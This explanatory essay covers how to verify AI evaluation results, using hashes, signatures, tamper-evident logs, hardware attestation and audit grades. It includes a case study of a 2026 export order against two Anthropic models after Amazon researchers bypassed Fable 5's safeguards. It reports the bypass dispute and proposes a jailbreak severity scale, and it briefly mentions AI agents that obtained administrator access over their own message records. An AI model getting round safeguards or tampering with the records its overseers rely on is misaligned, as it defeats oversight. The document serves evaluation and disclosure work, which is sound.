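The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If the evaluator publishes the hash of a transcript, anyone who later receives the transcript can recalculate the hash and detect an edit. Comparing file sizes can miss edits. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that repeatedly checked public web pages and found 298 with changed hashes, of which 294 were exactly the same length as before.

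An evaluator can also hash the model's files. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend checking a hash or signature before a remote test so that the developer can't substitute a less dangerous model for the one it promised.

A hash doesn't show who made the file, so the evaluator adds a digital signature made with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone forging a report in the evaluator's name can't produce a valid signature without stealing the secret key. But the evaluator can still sign a false report.

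Readers may also want proof that the evaluator chose its scoring rule before seeing the results. The evaluator can make a time-stamped commitment by publishing the rule's hash on a dated page that somebody else controls, then releasing the rule itself after the test. The hashed file should include a long random number, because outsiders can otherwise guess short contents. If a file held only a score out of 20, a stranger could calculate all 21 possible hashes and see which one matched. Readers should also ask how many commitments the evaluator made, since someone who commits to five predictions can later reveal only the one that came true.

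The evaluator's software can record every run in a log that an outside organisation helps protect, so that the evaluator cannot quietly delete failed runs. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and the organisation regularly receives the latest hash. If the evaluator removes a run, the remaining entries no longer match the hash the organisation holds. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to detect false website certificates.

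An evaluator, or a company that hosts the model, could still invent a run and log it correctly. Hardware attestation makes this much harder. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's owner can't change a program while it runs. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A reader who knows the correct hashes can confirm that the stated test program and model produced the result.

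*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype, which the researchers tried with Llama 3.1. They load the model, the test program and the questions into sealed hardware, run the test, and publish a signed result in a public registry. A few months earlier, Tlaie and Farrell had considered it unknown whether such hardware could handle models with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). The prototype partly answers this question, since even the smallest Llama 3.1 has eight billion parameters, but the leading models are far larger.

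| Tampering or fault | First method that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits a transcript after the evaluator has published its hash | Hash |
| Somebody invents a report in the evaluator's name | Signature |
| The evaluator changes its scoring rule after seeing the results | Time-stamped commitment |
| The evaluator deletes a failed run from the log | Log with an outside witness |
| The evaluator or host invents a run | Hardware attestation |
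| An attacker has broken the processor's own security | None |
| The test measures the wrong thing | None |

The last row is the easiest to forget, because valid signatures look like proof of quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander call a high grade for a badly designed audit "well-attested irrelevance". An authentic log of a model answering easy chemistry questions doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

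Authentic records can also be incomplete. The company that checked web pages excluded 82 of its 3,413 addresses because its software may have read only part of each page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. A cut-off copy can have a valid hash and signature, but it is evidence only about the part the software read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what the auditor left out.

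### Grading the evidence behind an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander's audit protocol grades evidence by who could falsify it undetected. It is a proposal for auditing AI agents, but its grades also suit test results.

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent's own account | The agent, its operator or its provider |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
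| 2 | Signed logs with an outside witness | A provider that invents records before logging them |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware or an equivalent proof | Someone who breaks the hardware's security |

The evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. Most of what METR and Redwood studied after the attack on Hugging Face would get a 1, because it came from OpenAI's records. Some of it might get a 0, because grade 1 assumes that an agent can't alter the provider's logs, and the agents involved had gained administrator access to the system that held their messages.

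Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated what their scheme implies for an imaginary company whose AI agent checks invoices. An internal team that used a second agent from the same model family and relied on the provider's logs would report about 6% of the errors in two of four categories and none in the others. An outside firm with different technology and attested records would report 77% to 90% of the errors in each category. These percentages are based on numbers the researchers assumed, so they can't predict how a real audit would perform.

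Grades can also depend on which evidence an assessor sees. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes another scheme that records the strength of evidence separately, from documentation to independent testing. Naik and colleagues used language models to rate 30 public AI agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents kept their level, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. Naik and colleagues have not yet validated the levels.

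The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 apply to an audit of a company rather than to a single record:

| Level | Time and access | How auditors check test results | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months; they question several versions of a model and can switch some safeguards off | They run their own tests | Available, with early pilots complete |
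| 2 | Months; they see some internal data and can remove all safeguards | They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Years; they have full access to all models | They monitor models continuously and check cryptographic records of training | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams take part | They use hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

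Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to need investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. They based their dates for levels 3 and 4 on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Parts of the higher levels already exist, such as the prototype for attested tests, but somebody still has to combine them and make them work across a whole company.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most to someone who receives a test result. Level 1 auditors may miss capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. Level 2 auditors can detect when the company has picked favourable results from a larger set, though they may still miss deliberate fraud.

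The same work can look very different under the two schemes. A company could earn the top evidence grade for one benchmark by running it on attested hardware, during an audit that reaches only level 1. If the company then announced that its audit met "the highest standard of evidence", the statement would be misleading because it would be true only of that benchmark.

### When the details are dangerous or secret

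A transcript of a model explaining how to make a biological weapon could help somebody make one, and the prompts that got past the model's safeguards could help many more people try. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, and evaluators want to keep their test questions from developers, who could train their next models on them. The AI Security Institute mentions guarantees that a company will not log its tests as one form of protection.

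STREAM lets developers leave dangerous details out of a public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms this in the report. STREAM calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is a statement by people and is unrelated to hardware attestation. Its value depends on how specific it is. Readers can judge how much checking took place if the institute writes "We read all 50 transcripts and agreed with the score in 48", but "We reviewed the evaluation" commits the institute to almost nothing.

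Evaluators can often remove the dangerous part of an example and keep the useful part. STREAM's sample of a redacted question omits the names of the virus and its genes but still shows what kind of answer the test required, roughly how much text was removed, and how hard the question was compared with the others. Evaluators can also substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. The AI Security Institute does this where a direct test would be dangerous, and asks experts whether the substitute is close enough to the real task.

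Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. Contracts can include penalties for leaks, but Tlaie and Farrell caution that these contracts should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

Technology may eventually make some of these compromises unnecessary. Sealed hardware can run secret questions on a secret model without showing either side the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the data, could do something similar without special hardware. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought it was still unclear whether such proofs would work for the largest language models.

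An evaluator that must redact a report can publish a hash of the full version beside the redacted one. A regulator who obtains the full report years later can then check that nobody has rewritten it. The evaluator should add a long random number to the full version before hashing it. Otherwise, if the only redaction is the name of a virus, a reader could try every likely name until the hash matched.

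## Acting before a claim is verified: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Repeating a test can take weeks, and an official who hears that a model is dangerous may not want to leave it in public use for that long. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about a day after such a warning. Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone. The public evidence is enough to reconstruct most of the case, but not to determine whether the order was justified.

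### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block many requests related to hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that the government knew the release date and did not object.

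Amazon's researchers soon found a way to get Fable 5 to give help that its safeguards were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, the day of Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

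On 12 June officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a "national security threat" without further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence "until further notice" before the company gave any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

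The letter restricted only foreigners, but Lutnick apparently wanted a full shutdown. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Commerce could move so fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially notify one company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this was lawful, since a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

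On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

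### The provenance graph

Several outlets reported the warning, but some may have relied on the same people. GeekWire credits The Information with the first report, which was based on two people familiar with the conversations, and also cites The Wall Street Journal. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* carries a Reuters story based on one unnamed person. Semafor cited a person close to the White House, Fortune cited two people familiar with Amazon, and Axios did not say how many sources it had. Excluding Axios and the Journal, the reports relied on six people if nobody spoke to two outlets, and perhaps only two or three if some did.

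Other outlets repeated these reports without adding new sources. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, credited the Journal. Techzine, in *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*, relayed Reuters but wrote that Jassy was among technology leaders who "met with" officials, while Reuters had reported only that they raised concerns.

These stories are all evidence that Amazon gave a warning, but they are very weak evidence that the danger was real, because none of them identifies its source as one of the researchers. Any number of people could overhear Jassy's call and confirm what he said without knowing whether he was right.

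Named sources later confirmed most of what unnamed sources had reported. On 13 June David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, identified the partner's researchers as Amazon's. The evidence for Jassy's personal role still comes from unnamed people. Amazon would not discuss its contacts with the government, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role to Congress.

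Amazon's researchers are the only known source of the technical finding. Their report went to Anthropic and to government officials. Anthropic then showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. Anthropic accepted that the bypass had worked, which is good evidence because the company would have preferred to deny it.

Some of the warnings to officials could have originated outside Amazon. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not report what they said or whether any of them had tested Fable 5. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one bypass. If so, the other callers may have been passing on Amazon's finding or expressing a general worry.

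The evidence may also have come from the government's own tests. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that this kind of assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. An unnamed US official told Axios that the government ran tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. Neither account establishes whether anyone tested the bypass before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Officials had a second origin for the evidence only if the tests came before the order; otherwise, they acted on Amazon's word.

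| Claim | Where the trail ends | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon warned the government | Several unnamed people, Sacks (who did not name Amazon) and Anthropic | Strong |
| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard | Amazon's report, which Anthropic reviewed and accepted on this point | Strong |
| The bypass gave attackers dangerous help that they couldn't get elsewhere | Officials' unpublished assessment, against Anthropic's own tests | Disputed |
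| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | One unnamed person | Weak |

### The China-linked claim

Citing one person, Albergotti (2026) reported on 13 June in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He said it was unclear how the White House had learned of the access, which organisation was involved, or how it had got in.

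The claim changed within a day. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described the suspicion as being that a China-linked group had already used the bypass Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article, at least as updated on 13 June, doesn't connect the group with the bypass. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* then repeated the new version. The rewording made the story much more alarming, because a hostile group now seemed to have used what Amazon had found in the laboratory. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) did better by quoting Semafor's wording and adding "if confirmed".

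Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the bypass and the export controls, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. Neither statement rules out that a group gained access, since officials may have had reasons to keep quiet about what they knew and a ban can be evaded.

The suspicion may have come from Anthropic's list of partners. The Washington Post reported that officials were alarmed to find that the list included a South Korean telecommunications company they believed had links to China. Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* identified the company as SK Telecom, which had told a Korean newspaper that it had "no ties to China". A person close to Anthropic told Wired that Anthropic regarded SK Telecom's access and Amazon's finding as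 separate issues.

No public evidence shows that SK Telecom was the "China-linked group". If it was, it had used Mythos with Anthropic's permission, and nobody had broken in. But an AI-generated summary in OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), an incident database entry, gives the telecom company's "unauthorized access" as the reason for the order. The page has a disclaimer that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views, but anyone who cites it as "OECD" will probably leave that out.

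### The case for the order and the case against it

Officials had good reason to believe Amazon. Its researchers had run the test themselves, and the company had worked with Mythos as one of the first Glasswing partners. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5's safeguards were the main thing keeping those abilities from the public. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and Commerce reluctantly issued the order. Sacks also argued, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Two administration officials and a senior White House official gave Cai and Haslett (2026) a similar account of officials' efforts to persuade the company, reported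 in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic replied on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had identified a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. No tester, according to the company, had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have some weaknesses, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all releases.

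In both accounts, the bypass worked, and Anthropic does not dispute that it declined to withdraw Fable 5 before the order. The accounts differ mainly on what else the bypass could unlock. If it unlocked only easy tasks like those in Amazon's report, Anthropic was right that the finding was minor. But officials were right to worry, even though Amazon's examples looked harmless, if the same method would have worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

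Anthropic's first statement was also less complete than its second. On 12 June the company mentioned only that Fable 5 had identified flaws. On 30 June it added the most worrying part of the report, that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Haste may explain the omission, since Anthropic wrote the first statement within hours of the order.

Both companies had a lot of money at stake. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to put in up to $20 billion more. It also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the shutdown hurt it directly. These losses make it harder to believe that Amazon invented the problem, although it also sells competing models. Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered the finding, which would raise more questions about its motive than answering a request would. Politico's source said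 the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, whereas Fortune's sources described Jassy bringing up the finding himself.

Anthropic wanted customers and investors to regard the bypass as minor. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it had filed to sell shares to the public. Officials had interests too, since the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and Sacks had spent months criticising the company. He denied that the dispute had influenced the order.

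### The comparison with other models

Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the results in Amazon's report. It found that three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

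This is the right kind of control comparison, and it weakens the claim that Fable 5 had revealed something unusual. But Anthropic ran it on its own behalf, and its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the transcripts, so a reader can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time or once in fifty tries, or how much the testers told each model about where to look. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't show what the bypass would have done with harder ones.

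No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the comparison. Several experts agreed with its conclusion, but on other grounds. Moussouris had read Amazon's report and thought the government's response "way out of line" with its contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic. He organised an open letter against the order that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios doesn't report how many of them had seen Amazon's report, so their signatures shouldn't count as separate checks of the facts.

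Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's description of CAISI's finding, and it concerns the safeguards rather than the comparison. The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had both found Anthropic's first changes insufficient and asked for more. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. A short public statement from CAISI would help more than either account.

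The AI safety non-profit FAR.AI ran a different test and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it found no universal bypass of Fable 5 within the limits of its testing. It estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to get one. FAR.AI probably tested the improved safeguards, since the leaderboard also includes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was still holding back when Fable 5 returned. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards that worried officials on 12 June.

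### How sure an official needs to be

An official who can't wait for these checks can still work out how sure she needs to be. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C the cost of the measure while checking goes on, and H the harm that the measure would prevent during that time if the claim is true. If she acts, she pays C whether or not the claim is true. If she waits, her expected loss is p × H. She should therefore act when:

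p > C ÷ H

Suppose shutting down a model during the checks would do 10 units of harm and could prevent 100. The threshold for acting is then 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, so she should act on a claim with a 15% chance of being true, even though the shutdown will probably prove unnecessary. If she applied this rule to many such claims, most of the shutdowns would be unnecessary, but they would do less harm than the others prevented.

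The harm goes well beyond the developer's lost sales. Security staff lose a tool that finds flaws in their own systems, and Defense One reported that parts of the NSA were among the users who lost Mythos 5.

H is easier to overestimate because it covers only the harm the measure would stop. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, shutting down this one stops very little. H might then fall from 100 to 5, which would raise the threshold to 200%, and no amount of evidence could justify the shutdown. Anthropic's comparison matters because Amazon's finding could be completely accurate and still be a poor reason to shut down Fable 5.

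At a threshold of 10%, counting sources carefully may not change the decision. The hospital claim from the discussion of Bayes' rule started at a probability of 10%, and one tester's report raised it to 31%. If the official mistakes a copy of that report for a second independent one, she calculates 64%, but she acts in either case because both figures are above the threshold.

The mistake can reverse her decision when the measure causes a larger loss. If the shutdown causes a loss of 40, the threshold is 40%. With one real source, her probability is 31% and she should wait, but if she counts the copy as a second source, it is 64% and she shuts down the model. Her expected loss is then 40 instead of about 31. Copies of a denial can cause the opposite mistake, for example if she counts every signature on an open letter as a separate reason to do nothing.

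### Narrower measures

The official usually has more choices than shutting down a model or leaving it alone. A developer could block one kind of request, restrict the model to customers whose identity it has checked, or watch suspicious accounts more closely. Suppose one of these narrower measures costs 5 and prevents half the harm, while the full shutdown still costs 40 and prevents all of it. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, which is the cost of the measure plus the expected harm it does not prevent.

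| Choice | If the claim has a 31% chance of being true | If it has a 64% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 31 | 64 |
| Narrow measure | 20 | 37 |
| Full shutdown | 40 | 40 |

The narrow measure is the best choice in both columns, so the official would choose correctly even if she had mistaken a copy for a second source. To decide whether to order the full shutdown instead, she applies the same rule to its extra cost and the extra harm it prevents. The full shutdown costs 35 more and prevents 50 more harm, so it is the better choice only above 70%.

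A narrow measure isn't always available in time. Anthropic later trained a new classifier, a small automated system that blocks harmful requests, and says it stops the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to an older model, so the user still gets an answer. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. It wasn't ready on 12 June, but Anthropic could perhaps have imposed a cruder block on security work that evening. If Sacks's account is right, the company's refusal to act helped to rule out a narrow measure.

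The order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the bypass Amazon reported concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5's partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so shutting off Mythos 5 did little about the danger Amazon had reported. Officials needed another reason to include Mythos 5, such as the suspicion about China-linked access, and the public evidence for that suspicion was much weaker.

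Officials had already handled one access problem more narrowly, by cutting off one company instead of every user. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* repeats Wired's report that the White House had SK Telecom's access to Mythos revoked days before the export controls. The 26 June letter was also fairly narrow, because it restored Mythos 5 only to organisations that the government had approved.

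Measures taken on early evidence should be easy to reverse. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 back on within a day, but that wouldn't undo the 18 days a hospital had gone without its security tool. An order "until further notice" also puts the burden of getting it lifted on the developer. A better order might expire after 72 hours unless an official signs a renewal that lists the completed checks and their results. The first check could be the comparison with older models, which might take only hours if the testers already have the report.

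### Evidence that officials cannot share

Officials sometimes have good reasons to keep evidence secret. Publishing a bypass before the developer has fixed it would tell attackers how to use it, and revealing how an agency learned about a foreign group could end its access to that information. But a developer can't fix a problem without knowing what it is. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to work out which report was "the basis of the government's directive".

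The developer needs the full technical finding, including the version tested and the transcripts, under an agreement not to publish them. It doesn't need to know who reported the finding. Other users and the public need a short description of the danger, how many origins the evidence has, and whether the government has repeated the test. Intelligence agencies already write such versions of secret reports, called tearlines, to share the content without the sources.

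On 12 June such a description might have read: "One outside company has shown us a way past Fable 5's safeguards. We have not yet repeated its test. We are also concerned about who has access to Mythos 5, and cannot publish that evidence." Nobody knows whether the second sentence would have been true. One advantage of requiring the description is that officials would have had to find out before signing.

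Someone outside the dispute should also see the secret material. Moussouris partly did this when she read Amazon's report and published her opinion of it, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, and as far as is known she had not seen any classified evidence. A reviewer whom both sides accept would be more persuasive, as would a judge or a congressional committee meeting in private. The reviewer should answer specific questions in public, such as whether anyone reproduced the bypass and whether it worked on a task that older models can't do.

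Readers who have only an agency's word should treat it as one report, and how much it changes their minds should depend on how likely the agency was to make the claim even if it were false. An official who has seen the evidence can reasonably act on it while an outsider remains unconvinced. The evidence should also stay secret only as long as there is a reason for secrecy. Once Anthropic had blocked the method in Amazon's report, publishing an edited version of the report was much less risky.

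### Reporting and rating bypasses afterwards

The restoration came with conditions. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. By its own account, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly about significant bypasses, and let them test the fixes.

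Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where outside researchers report security flaws to companies, and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Axios expected the clearinghouse to handle reports of bypasses too, and Anthropic agreed to take part. If it had been working, technical staff could have assessed Amazon's report before it reached a cabinet secretary by phone.

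The company also drafted a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how much more a user can do than with tools that already exist.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same method unlocks.
- Ease of weaponization: how little work it takes to turn the method into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the method.

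ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, gives the range of ratings as CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

The scale would have clarified the June dispute without settling it. Anthropic would have given Amazon's finding a low score for capability gain, citing its comparison with other models. Officials who thought the bypass could unlock Mythos-class abilities would have given it a high one. The two sides could then have designed a test of capability gain alone. They would still have needed someone to run it, and a developer rating bypasses of its own model has an interest in low scores.

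In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers. He writes that developers listen to researchers who report bypasses, but dispute how serious a finding is, choose when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act. Some researchers may not report their findings, because looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use. Researchers whom developers ignore have a reason to go to the government or the press instead.

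The government's side of the arrangements was formally voluntary. Under the June executive order, developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't do so. Developers that remember what happened to Fable 5 may feel they have little choice but to share their models.

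In July 2026 Anthropic described the rating scale as its current thinking and asked for criticism. It is unclear whether other developers had adopted the scale by late 2026, or whether the clearinghouse had begun to handle reports of bypasses. Anyone who receives a rating on this scale should ask who gave it, which version of the scale they used, and whether they had seen the full report.
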